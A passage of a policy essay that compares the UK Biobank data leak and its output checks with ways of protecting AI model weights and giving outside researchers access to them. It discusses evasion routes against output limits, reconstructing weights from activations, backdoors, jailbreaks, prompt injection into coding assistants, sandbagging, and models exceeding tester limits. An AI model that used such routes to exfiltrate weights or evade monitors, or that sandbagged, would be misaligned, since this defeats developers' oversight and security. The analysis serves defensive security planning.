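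The first plan was a strict limit on the size of exported files, with daily monitoring, according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* (2026). A limit low enough to stop the theft would also stop legitimate genetic studies with large result files. At 100 bytes a person, a table of all 500,000 participants takes up 50 megabytes. A study that tests ten million points in the genome, with 50 bytes of results for each, produces a 500-megabyte file.

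By June the committee had decided that the platform should stay shut until its outputs were being checked. Staff would do this at first. Later, an automated system would hold each file in an airlock while AI software checked whether it contained participants' records. In April UK Biobank expected this system around the end of 2026, but the committee's summary gives early 2027, and the detailed timetable in its annex runs to June 2027.

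The committee expects that, with either kind of check, the incident "should no longer be possible", which is too confident. A check would probably catch a plain table of records but could miss records hidden in spare digits. In the results of the genome study above, twelve unnecessary digits in each of ten million rows could hold about 50 megabytes, or 100 bytes on every participant.

In *UKB-RAP* (2026), Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, planned a phased reopening from September. Nobody could download results at first, and a manual check with limited capacity would follow later in the year. He would admit only institutions that had completed their training and annual reports and had deleted data from finished projects. According to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, reopening also depended on assurance from external experts and approval from the public bodies that supply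 health records, both of which were outside its control. UK Biobank also promised controls on uploads from untrusted sources.

The platform did not reopen in September. According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news report, Collins wrote on 22 October that an independent security company had confirmed that the platform met its requirements. When the report appeared on 13 November, UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and health data bodies. SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach* lists compulsory two-factor login, logout after 15 minutes of inactivity, and limits on data transfers among the new measures. The latest sign of progress is the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), an invitation to a session on 16 December about the "staged reopening". It gives no date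 for Manchester's researchers to regain access.

The closure was planned for a few weeks but had lasted more than six months. Researchers reported missed thesis and conference deadlines, and Collins extended all projects by six months to compensate. In the summer UK Biobank was not accepting new applications and had stopped adding data. It expects the next data release in the first half of 2027 (*When will there be any new data releases?*, 2026). An AI company that discovered a similar gap would also have to choose between stopping its research and leaving the gap open, so it would do better to build the check before it admits users.

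An output check need not treat anyone as a suspect, because it applies to every file, and ONS, SAIL and OpenSAFELY have run one for years without driving researchers away. This answers the concern of one scientist, whose comments the Science Media Centre published, who thinks the committee struck the right balance because treating every researcher as a risk would "throttle the science".

### Records posted along with code

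Before the Xianyu listings, researchers had put participants' data online by accident. Scientific journals increasingly ask for the code behind a paper, and many researchers publish theirs on GitHub. If a data file sits in the same folder as the code, a careless upload includes both. Last March UK Biobank confirmed that this had happened dozens of times. According to a Guardian investigation cited in the BMJ editorial, the charity had issued at least 80 legal takedown notices.

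UK Biobank says the problem grew during 2025. It now scans for misplaced data every day and has suspended a major US university because one of its researchers was careless. UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* made a training course compulsory from 31 March 2026 and offers researchers a program that checks their own repositories. These measures are sensible, but anyone can copy a public file before a scan finds it. GitHub also keeps earlier versions of a project, so a file deleted from the current version remains in the history.

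OpenSAFELY's users also publish their code, but they write it on dummy data and never have a file of real records to upload. The committee argues that the same would be true of its own platform, because if the data stay inside, researchers who post their code have no data to post with it. This is right for new projects once the export gap is closed, but it does not protect the copies that UK Biobank handed out before 2024.

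About 1,500 institutions were allowed to download data under the old arrangement, and about 700 have not confirmed that they deleted the data. Another 200 or so have exemptions from the 2024 restriction. UK Biobank's contract allows it to audit these institutions, and the committee wants audits to focus on the riskiest cases. An audit can find a copy on a university server, but it can hardly prove that nobody has another on a memory stick.

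### Leaked model weights

Meta ran a similar risk when it gave researchers copies of LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 and 65 billion weights. It announced the models on 24 February 2023 and sent them to approved applicants under a licence for non-commercial research. About a week later, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a link that let anyone download them. Meta had no platform it could shut down to stop the copying, and the files kept circulating after it sent takedown notices. In July it released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

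Each additional copy makes a leak more likely. Suppose 1,500 recipients, as many as the institutions that downloaded UK Biobank data, each have one chance in 1,000 of leaking. The probability that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 78%.

Everyone who receives a model's weights has the whole model, so a single leak is enough to expose all of it. A project that leaks health records exposes only the fields it received, although that may still be a lot of data.

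In January 2024, a model with 70 billion weights appeared under the name Miqu on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a version of an old Mistral model. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning that it stored each weight in fewer bits, but people could still run it, just as the altered tables on Xianyu were still usable.

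Mensch also said the copy carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that can show where a copy came from. The identifiers in UK Biobank's files served the same purpose by accident. Such marks help an owner find the careless customer or project only after the leak, and they may not point to a single source. The screenshot and the dataset linked to listing 2 pointed to different hospitals.

Outsiders have taken weights as well. NovelAI, an American company that sells text and image generators, reported a breach of its code repositories in October 2022, and copies of its image model were soon circulating online.

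An engineer's theft of trade secrets from Google closely followed the Biobank pattern, although he took documents about AI chips and data centres rather than model weights. He had permission to read the confidential files. According to US prosecutors, he copied text from them into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded the PDFs to a personal account, which helped him avoid detection. They also said a colleague scanned his badge at a Google office while the engineer was in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

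### Leaks that nobody reports

The public knows about most of these leaks because somebody advertised them. The sellers on Xianyu wanted buyers, and the person who posted LLaMA wanted others to download it. Somebody who copies records or weights for a single employer or a government has a strong reason to keep it secret.

UK Biobank's own monitoring detected none of the listings, and the committee's security expert thinks the charity might never have known about them without the tip-off. The company that runs the platform reports unusual downloads, but only after they have happened. The tip about MUMDATA led to a case that the search of Xianyu had missed, which suggests there may be others, so three listings in a year are weak evidence of how often records leave.

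UK Biobank has since received audit logs going back to mid-2024 and is reviewing them, although they may be incomplete. A log that records only a file's name and size can't show whether a 50-megabyte "results" file held results. An AI company could avoid this problem by keeping an exact copy of everything it releases, together with the code that produced it. If it later learned of a new way to hide weights in a file, it could check its old releases for signs of that method.

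## Who the attackers are for health records and for model weights

Statistical offices and health bodies mostly guard against approved analysts who make mistakes and curious outsiders who read published results. People who study the theft of model weights also expect criminal gangs, bribed employees and foreign intelligence services. An AI company that copies these organizations' methods therefore needs to know which attackers the methods can stop.

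### The motivated intruder and the careless analyst

In the UK, anyone who wants to publish anonymised data has to consider whether a "motivated intruder" could identify the people in it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, used this test in its 2012 code of practice and kept it in the guidance it adopted in March 2025. An information rights tribunal has also recognised the test, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

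Another law firm, Boyes Turner, summarises the test by saying that the owner should assume the intruder is reasonably competent, can use resources such as the internet, and will investigate, for example by asking people who know the person in the records. Under the 2012 code, the owner did not have to assume that the intruder would hack into computers, use special equipment or commit burglary.

The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* names two signs that information still identifies people, "singling out" and "linkability". Suppose a council publishes records of accidents at its swimming pools with the names removed. A man who knows that his neighbour broke her wrist there in May finds only one broken wrist that month. He has singled out her record, which may also give her age and medical conditions. If the record carries a code that also appears in the council's library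 data, he can link the two and learn what she borrows.

The law firm Slaughter and May explains that the owner may disregard purely hypothetical ways of identifying someone and concentrate on what is reasonably likely. This makes sense for a publisher, who could release almost nothing if every conceivable attack counted. But the test covers only what a release reveals, not the risk from people who break into the system that holds the full records or from analysts who already have access to it.

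Data bodies base their view of analysts on experience with academics. Desai and colleagues attribute most breaches to mistakes and most of the rest to shortcuts, and output checkers assume that researchers don't hide data in their files. This experience comes from detected breaches, and a careful thief is harder to detect than a careless researcher. The UK Biobank listings also showed that a thief may be using an approved account.

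Health records attract professional attackers too. In 2015 the American health insurer Anthem disclosed that hackers had stolen the records of nearly 79 million people, and US prosecutors later charged a member of a hacking group based in China. Anthem held the records for its business rather than for research, so the theft shows only that such attackers exist. A research environment that holds half a million people's records could also be a target.

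### Five kinds of attacker

The American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts about the theft of model weights, including 14 senior employees of leading AI companies. It listed 38 methods of attack, from exploiting outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins. It sorted attackers into five "operational capacities" by how much they can spend on one operation.

| Capacity | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget up to |
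|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Individual professional hackers | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten people, several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Intelligence agencies on ordinary operations | 100 people, a year | $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

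The motivated intruder would be in the top row, but has less technical skill than RAND's amateurs. The bottom two rows describe organisations that can intercept communications and give their staff legal cover. RAND estimates that each leading state can carry out more than 100 operations of the fourth kind a year.

Insiders share the third row with crime syndicates because stopping either takes a similar investment. A senior researcher has far less money than a syndicate, but she already has access. The experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

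RAND matches each capacity with a security level, a set of measures that would probably stop attackers of that capacity. Level 2 consists mainly of ordinary good practice, applied everywhere. It does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Level 3 covers insiders and requires two independent layers of defence, so that either should hold even if the other fails completely. Level 4 requires four layers and level 5 requires eight. In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet reach level 5, and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

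The levels are based on expert opinion, and the experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. Some thought level 3 would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because, according to many of the security officials RAND interviewed, most attacks by well-resourced states never become public.

RAND also tells companies to expect methods of attack that nobody has discovered yet, whereas the ICO lets owners ignore hypothetical ones. RAND warns that extra spending against one kind of attack, such as hacking, does not make up for weak defenses against another, such as bribery. Culnane and colleagues made a similar point about the Five Safes when they compared the framework to a house of cards.

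### Fewer people and narrower access

For level 3, RAND advises companies to let fewer people access the weights, and only through software that makes copying difficult. No researcher should be able to read a checkpoint file directly.

1. Researchers use a fixed set of functions that the security team has reviewed, much as users of Statistics Canada's system do. The review has to consider repeated use, because a function that returns a single weight can return all of them if someone calls it often enough.
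2. Researchers upload any code they like to a server that holds the weights, and the server limits how much comes out.
3. Researchers work freely on computers in a room without network connections, and guards make sure that no electronic device goes in or out. This resembles a census research data centre, but with a stricter rule on phones.

The second arrangement is essentially job submission, with a limit on output volume instead of a check on content. RAND gives the example of a server that sends out at most 400 kilobytes an hour, or 3.5 gigabytes a year. A trillion-weight model stored at 4 bits a weight takes up 500 gigabytes, so a thief would need about 140 years to extract it at that speed.

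RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a monthly allowance of one gigabyte, with a ceiling of perhaps 50 accounts. A single thief would need about 42 years to take the whole model. Fifty accounts working together could take it in ten months, because their combined allowance would be 600 gigabytes a year, far more than RAND's example of a yearly total below 1% of the model's size. The allowances are safe only if the company also limits the total for all accounts.

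Many large models use a "mixture of experts", in which different parts of the network handle different inputs, and RAND thinks a quarter of such a model might already be dangerous. It therefore advises companies to leave a wide safety margin by assuming that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the stored file.

At level 3, at most 100 people should be able to run their own code under an output limit, at most 50 should be able to use the isolated room, and at most 20 should be able to copy the weights. At least two people have to approve any change to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive, have to approve each full copy of the weights. These rules make theft harder for one dishonest employee, or for an outsider who has taken over one employee's account, because either would need an accomplice.

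The experts disagreed about both parts of this advice. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or impractical. Some thought limits on output were extremely useful and almost no trouble, while others thought they were ineffective and harmed legitimate work. The experience of JoSuA's users suggests that people can work under a limit on output volume, but those users produce tables and regressions, and AI researchers may need much larger files.

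### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Two years later RAND extended its scheme to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts. They note that better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

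Some of the most valuable methods are also easy to explain, so these secrets have no "size defense". Workshop participants said that a method as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The report lists 44 attacks, including six that matter mainly for stealing insights, such as reading over someone's shoulder, drawing a researcher out in conversation and approaching former employees. Participants rated several, including the use of exposed passwords, as feasible even for amateurs.

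Model weights and training methods are useful to different thieves. A thief who steals the weights can run the model immediately but gets only that model. A training method is useful for every later model, but only to a thief with the computers, data and engineers to train one. A small criminal group would therefore gain more from the weights, whereas a rival company or a state with its own AI industry might prefer the method.

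Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' main principle of protection is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people know all of it. At the higher levels, a company would also have to restrict its researchers' travel and communication. It would need a rule as strict as the Census Bureau's ban on discussing unreleased results outside the room, and would have just as much trouble enforcing it.

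### Risks from outside evaluators

Companies also let outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert examined the security risks of such testing in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They consulted 39 experts and held three workshops between October and December 2025.

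Their access-risk matrix rates seven types of access for eight kinds of risk. A "high" rating means the access is a main route for the attack, which would be much harder without it. The table gives ratings for the risks closest to theft. "Copying the method" means learning enough about how the developer trained the model to build something similar.

| Type of access | Stealing the model | Copying the method | Accidental exposure |
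|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and reading answers | Medium | Low | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | Not applicable | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | High | High |
| Test data and results | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium |

The row for questions and answers reflects the risk of distillation, which needs no access to the weights. The ratings for accidental exposure are as high as those for theft, so even honest evaluators need controls. On this point, RUSI's analysis is closer than RAND's to the data bodies' view of the careless analyst.

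Hurel and colleagues call their ratings "merely indicative" and open to change. The ratings don't cover how likely an attack is or how much it would cost, so the matrix can't show whether a medium risk from a state is worse than a high one from a careless tester. The matrix also gives no rating for stolen passwords where evaluators use tools and network connections, although another table in the same paper lists that as a risk.

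Google supported the project, and staff of leading AI companies attended the workshops. The paper's disclaimer states that its views do not necessarily represent Google's. Still, Google develops models that outsiders want to test, and a list of security risks can give a developer reasons to refuse access. The paper presents secure access as a way to allow more testing and does not argue for refusal. It makes developers responsible for all the technical controls, including environments that nobody can export files from.

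### What one company has promised

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard in May 2025, it reported protecting model weights with more than 100 security controls, including requiring two people to approve access. It had also begun to limit how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights.

Anthropic stated that the standard covered criminal groups, corporate spies and most employees, but not state programmes aimed specifically at the company. It also excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who already had access to systems that process the weights or could request it. In an AI company, that group is likely to include many of the researchers who would use a job submission system. The approval rule and the limit on outgoing data would still hinder such insiders, but Anthropic did not claim to stop them.

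This statement is more than a year old, and the company has presumably changed its defences since. Outsiders also can't check it.

### The two settings compared

The differences between records and weights do not all point the same way.

| Point of comparison | Records | Weights | Easier to protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the secret | As little as one bit | Hundreds of gigabytes | Weights |
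| Leak of 1% of the file | Exposes 1% of the people | Probably useless | Weights |
| Attacker's likely budget | Usually small | Up to a state's | Records |
| Fear of the law | Strong among academics | Weak among foreign agents | Records |
| Trust in the operator | The public has to trust it | It guards its own property | Weights, in part |
| Analysis code | Can be public | Usually secret | Records |
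| Author of the code | Usually a named researcher | Often an AI system | Records |

A thief needs nearly all of a model's weights, which gives the company time to react. If it notices the theft after 1% of the weights have left, it has probably lost nothing of value, although RAND warns that this could change. A hospital that notices a theft of records at the same point still has to tell the affected patients that strangers may know their diagnoses. A complete theft is worse for model weights than for records, because the thieves can remove the model's safeguards, and the victims of its misuse may have no connection with the company.

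Attackers have reason to spend more on stealing model weights than on stealing most research records. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for the computing that trained GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. An operation in the fourth row of RAND's table, which costs up to $10 million, would be cheap by comparison, even if most attempts failed. A household's income in LISSY is worth almost nothing to a stranger. But a database of millions of patients may be worth a great deal to a state looking for people to blackmail, so the difference between records and weights is smaller for the largest collections.

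The legal penalties that deter academics do little to deter a foreign agent or an employee under threat. RAND lists extortion as an attack method, and someone who fears for her family may fear prison less. Colleagues may help more than the law. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report which found that, in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking information, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. RAND therefore recommends that companies train staff to report such behaviour and make reporting easy.

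Patients have to trust the body that holds their records, whereas an AI company guards its own property and would suffer from its theft. But the company would bear only part of the harm, so it may spend less on security than the public would want. RAND similarly warns that one security team's peculiar view could have consequences far beyond its company. AI companies also rent computers from cloud providers and have to trust those providers' staff and machines. RAND's security level 3 therefore requires separate machines for the weights and no access for outside services.

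**Public or secret code.** OpenSAFELY publishes its researchers' code, but an AI researcher's code may contain the methods that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want to protect. Even an internal log of the code would undo compartmentalisation if every researcher could read it. The company would have to limit access to a small group of readers, so thieves would have less reason to fear being noticed.

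The data bodies' methods rely on a person having written the program or at least understanding it. AI systems now write much of the code at AI companies, and a researcher may submit a job without having read every line. Training courses, contracts and the fear of losing a career have no effect on software. In 2026, several AI models exceeded the limits their testers had set. Hurel and colleagues treat such misbehaviour as a separate category of risk and mostly leave it aside.

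An outsider may also influence the code without breaking in, by hiding instructions in a document that a coding assistant reads. Assistants with access to a company's whole codebase may reveal one team's secrets to another, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Researchers who use OpenSAFELY can also ask an AI system to write their code, but it would normally see only dummy data. In an AI company, the system that writes the code may be a version of the model whose weights the code will read. A reviewer who relies on knowing and trusting the author has much less basis for judging code written by an AI system, but a limit on outgoing data works the same way whoever wrote the program.

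### The case against the comparison

A sceptic could argue that the comparison with health and census research is misleading because LISSY's good record came from users with little reason to attack it. An intelligence agency that wanted a model would bypass the job system, perhaps by using an undisclosed flaw in the server's software, bribing an administrator or placing its own candidate in the company. RAND identified eight methods of attack that are probably feasible only for the two most capable categories of attacker, and the data bodies' published rules hardly mention such attackers. A company that trusted its job system might then neglect the security of its servers and administrators.

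The sceptic is right about the track record, and the argument is also a good reason not to treat remote execution as a complete defence. Level 3 requires a second, independent layer anyway.

But the design does not depend on its users being honest. RAND consulted specialists in security and AI, not statisticians, and still recommended a server that accepts code and limits what comes out. A spy who takes over a researcher's laptop can then get only as much output as the researcher is allowed. The only people worth bribing for the whole file are the few who run the system, perhaps the 20 whom RAND would allow to make copies, rather than everyone who does experiments.

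The disagreement is therefore about the servers and the people who run them. If an attacker controls the machine that enforces the limit, the limit gives no protection. Data bodies have vetted administrators and locked rooms, but they have little published experience of defending against a determined state. For that part, a company would do better to consult people who protect military secrets, and RAND's level 5 already includes protection equivalent to the rules for top secret information.

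## What AI researchers need from a model, and remote access tried so far

A limit on outgoing data is useful only if researchers can still do their work under it, and their needs vary widely. Someone checking whether a model will explain how to make a poison needs only its answers, but someone studying why it refuses needs its activations, the numbers it calculates internally while working on an answer.

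### What researchers asked for in 2023

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) classified 66 AI safety papers by the type of model access each used, and interviewed 12 researchers. To build the sample, they started with papers published since 2020 by five AI organisations, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, then added work that cited those papers.

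They sorted the papers into four fields. Alignment research aims to make models honest, helpful and responsive to what users want. Evaluation measures what models can do and how safe they are. Interpretability research aims to explain how models work inside, and robustness research aims to keep them reliable when the input is unusual or hostile. The table shows how many papers used each type of access to the models they studied.

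| Model studied | Alignment | Evaluation | Interpretability | Robustness | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own organisation's model | 11 | 5 | 14 | 2 | 32 |
| Openly available model | 8 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 22 |
| Public question-and-answer service | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Several of these | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

No paper on alignment or interpretability relied only on a public service. Almost three-quarters of the alignment papers involved fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. Interpretability researchers were the most likely to read or change a model's internals. The sample starts from company papers, so it probably overstates how much safety research uses private models.

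Seven of the interviewees, all academics, told Bucknall and Trager that access often determined which projects they took on. One researcher was interested in how models keep track of what x and y stand for after a user has defined them. The largest closed models did this easily, but an open model with 20 billion weights struggled, so there was little point in using it to study the ability.

Researchers also make mistakes when they lack facts about a model. One author published an explanation of a model's behaviour that assumed its developer had trained it on human ratings, then learned from several credible sources that the developer had not.

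Interpretability researchers asked for the most access. "You'd need everything," one said. They disagreed about whether a company could let them experiment on a model's internals without revealing its activations or weights. One thought researchers could map which parts of a model handle a task without seeing either. Another objected that such a map would reveal the number and sizes of the model's components, which is too little data for a limit on data volume to protect.

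Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies build a research service offering raw scores, fine-tuning, stable versions and families of related models. They left out reading and changing a model's internals because the internals were sensitive and the methods that use them were immature. They also suggested that a board independent of the company's own research could decide who gets access. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) asked policymakers to create an independently mediated access programme, so that companies alone would not decide who gets access.

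### Why answers alone are not enough

If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who sees only its answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous one. If the dangerous answer is a single word, a tester who sees the model's scores can calculate that answer's probability from one attempt.

A model may behave well until its prompt contains a particular phrase, a fault that researchers call a backdoor. Five words from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10²⁵ phrases, too many to try. Stephen Casper of MIT and others argued in 2024 that auditors who can only query a model can't reliably find backdoors or jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards).

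Casper also co-wrote a newer paper that takes up this argument, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). It reports that white-box access has helped researchers find harmful behaviour that question-and-answer testing had missed, and look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. But this evidence comes from open models. According to the paper, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model by January 2026.

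Researchers with purely scientific aims face the same limits. According to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), closed models allow only limited and noisy measurements. The paper identifies no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, two early language models, that gives users the probability of any word they choose. Developers have a security reason to withhold these probabilities, since Carlini and colleagues used a model's scores to recover its last layer.

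Open weights are enough to evaluate and compare models and to answer many interpretability questions. To find out how training data shaped a model's behaviour, researchers often also need the data, earlier checkpoints, or gradients, which show how training on an example would change each weight.

### What outside evaluators receive

Most outside evaluators see only a model's answers, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits the companies that sign it to giving evaluators "appropriate" access, but leaves open what counts as appropriate. To clarify the term, Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each including everything in the one before.

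| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answers and written reasoning, from versions with and without safeguards | System prompt, outline of training topics, statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, low-risk models |
| 2 | Fine-tuning, word probabilities, responses of safety filters | Detailed description of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Large gains in ability |
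| 3 | Activations, gradients, full scores, fine-tuning towards any goal | Breakdown of training data, full internal reports | More than 20 business days | Release decisions that depend on the results |

Level 1 also includes "model checkpoints", meaning that evaluators can query versions from different points in training but do not receive the files. The paper's general classification counts a limited view of activations as an intermediate form of access, but its list for level 2 leaves them out. An interpretability researcher with level 2 access would therefore lack the activations she most needs.

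Time is often the tightest limit. The EU code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Submitting jobs and waiting for people to check the results would leave even less time. OpenSAFELY's checkers aim to reply within five working days, so an evaluator with one week might receive a single set of results and have no time to follow it up.

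Evaluators can't check some of the information they receive. For example, OpenAI told METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. Government institutes have received more information. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American AI institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with details of the filters' design and known weaknesses.

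Charnock and colleagues believe that leading companies could offer level 2 now without much risk. They worked from public documents, so some evaluators may already have more access than the paper describes. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reports that experts still share no working definition of access, which makes comparison difficult. Hurel and colleagues rate reading a model's internals as a high risk for theft, which helps explain why level 3 is still only a proposal.

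In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. The word "embedded" does not specify their level of access. An evaluator who works in the building but can only use a chat window would still be at level 1. One with the same access as a staff researcher would need the same controls as staff, and perhaps more, because evaluators who work for several companies could carry one company's methods to another. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines "clean teams" as people who see confidential information but take no part in their organisation's competitive decisions. That protects against deliberate use of the information, but an evaluator would still remember one client's training methods when working for the next.

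### Which work can run as submitted jobs

The three levels rank what an evaluator can see and do. Under job submission, a program can use activations or gradients that the researcher never sees, as Bucknall and Trager recognised in 2023. She can train a probe on activations without looking at them. A probe is a small model that predicts something from activations, such as whether a statement is true. She can also set part of a model to zero and see how the model's answers change without knowing the original values.

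The security of the weights therefore depends on how much has to leave the secure environment. The table sorts common kinds of work by that amount.

| Work | What the program uses | What has to leave | Suits job submission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing what a model can do | Answers | Marks and some sample answers | Yes |
| Measuring how likely an answer is | Raw scores | A few probabilities | Yes |
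| Training a probe | Activations | The probe and its accuracy | Yes |
| Searching for inputs that defeat the safeguards | Gradients | The inputs it finds | Yes |
| Testing what further training brings out | Fine-tuning | Test results; the new weights stay | Yes |
| Exploring behaviour that nobody understands yet | Activations, changed many times | Charts and examples | Only slowly |
| Tracing behaviour to its source in training | Training data, checkpoints, gradients | Passages from the data | Only if the passages may leave |

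How much data has to leave the servers running the model depends on where the researcher trains the probe. In a model of width 4,096, the activations at one layer take up about 8 kilobytes per word, at two bytes a number. If she downloads the activations for a million words and trains the probe on her own machine, about 8 gigabytes have to leave. If she trains it next to the model, only the finished probe has to leave, and it takes up about 8 kilobytes.

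Large files of activations are also dangerous in themselves. Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with comprehensive access to activations can approximate the weights "without significant difficulty". For a step that only multiplies its inputs by weights, the attack is a simpler version of the one on the last layer, because the attacker also knows the inputs and can solve for the actual weights. The attacker still has to receive at least as many numbers as she recovers, so a cap on volume protects against this attack too. Biswas and colleagues found that other steps are harder to solve.

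Job submission suits exploratory research least, because the researcher chooses each step after seeing the last result. An interviewee told Bucknall and Trager that interpretability research might one day be done through a controlled service, but that "it's not true yet". Job submission is also awkward for work in which people read and label thousands of answers, since the answers must either leave the company or appear on a screen inside it.

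### Experiments on hosted open models

Researchers outside the AI companies can already run experiments on a model's internals remotely. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Northeastern University built with money from the US National Science Foundation, hosts large models on a supercomputer in Illinois. Users write their experiments with NNsight, a free software package.

The builders of NDIF, a remote-access service, were mainly trying to save money. A model with 530 billion weights needs about a terabyte of memory on specialised chips, which few universities can afford. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, examined 184 interpretability papers. Of those written since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on a common multiple-choice test of knowledge, although much better open models existed.

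A job runs in five steps.

1. The researcher downloads an outline of the model, which gives its structure without the weights.
2. She writes her experiment in PyTorch, a standard toolkit for AI research, inside a marked block of code. NNsight records the instructions without running them, and can check that the sizes of the numbers fit together.
3. NNsight turns the recorded instructions into a graph that shows which calculation depends on which, and sends it to NDIF as a text file.
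4. NDIF's computers insert her calculations between the model's own and run everything together. For the largest models, each of several machines holds part of the weights.
5. She receives only the values that she marked for saving.

In one demonstration, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues prompt an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 with "The truth is the". Their code raises the values of three units in a middle layer, and the model then continues with a word such as "lie" instead of "truth". With NNsight, changing the values and requesting the result takes three lines of code.

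An experiment can't use a value from a late layer to change an earlier layer in the same run, because the value would then depend on itself. There are few other restrictions. Users can call all 217 of PyTorch's basic operations on numbers, calculate gradients, change weights and train. They work on a copy of the weights, so their changes don't affect others using the model at the same time.

Statistics Canada's system also accepts only known operations, but its list of operations protects the data. NNsight's operations are general enough that a user could presumably mark the weights themselves for saving, and the published design doesn't limit the size of results or check their content. It needs neither safeguard because NDIF hosts models that anyone can download, such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1. NDIF's experience is therefore good evidence that researchers can work this way, but it doesn't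 show whether working this way keeps a model secret.

Speed was not an obstacle to remote access. In tests on models with up to 66 billion weights, remote jobs were faster than the same experiments on a dedicated machine when the model had about 3 billion weights or more. A dedicated machine first has to load the model, which takes longer for larger models, whereas NDIF keeps its models loaded. Communication with the remote server added a roughly constant delay.

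NDIF was also compared with Petals, another shared system, which spreads a model over many people's computers. To change activations, a Petals user has to receive them, alter them on her own machine and send them back. NDIF was about as fast as Petals for ordinary use but much faster for experiments that change activations, because it does the calculation on the server and can return a single number. Moving large files of activations is slow as well as risky, so researchers who want quick results have a reason besides security to keep the output small.

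NDIF's *The Fabric* recommends developing a method with a small model on one's own computer, then running the same code on a large model. The small model serves the same purpose as OpenSAFELY's dummy data, with the advantage of being a real model rather than a file of random entries. But it may lack the behaviour the researcher wants to study. The researcher who wanted to know how models keep track of x and y could have tested her code on a small model, but she could not have learned whether her idea was right until she ran the code on the large one.

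Access is free for research and teaching, but users of the publicly funded computers need an American affiliation or collaborator. People can also run experiments on NDIF's website without writing code. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* claims more than 100 universities and laboratories and over 1,000 research citations, but doesn't explain how it counts them.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can't use the system to study closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude. They consider it technically feasible for companies to adopt the system while keeping their weights secret. A company could probably reuse the job format, but it would have to add output controls, which NDIF has never needed.

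### OpenMined's approach and secure enclaves

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has proposed a method for audits that closely resembles OpenSAFELY's. According to Bucknall and Trager, the auditor would write code using mock pieces of the AI system and its data, and the company would then run the code on the real ones. OpenMined's *Jobs API (.jobs)* documents software that could handle such requests. The server queues jobs, runs them in order and reports their progress. It may also return intermediate results while a job is running, and a company that limits output would have to count these towards the limit.

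This arrangement hides the model from the auditor, but the company can still see the auditor's questions. If it sees them in advance, it could train its model to pass the test. Health bodies rarely face an equivalent problem, because they gain nothing by cheating on a researcher's study of patients.

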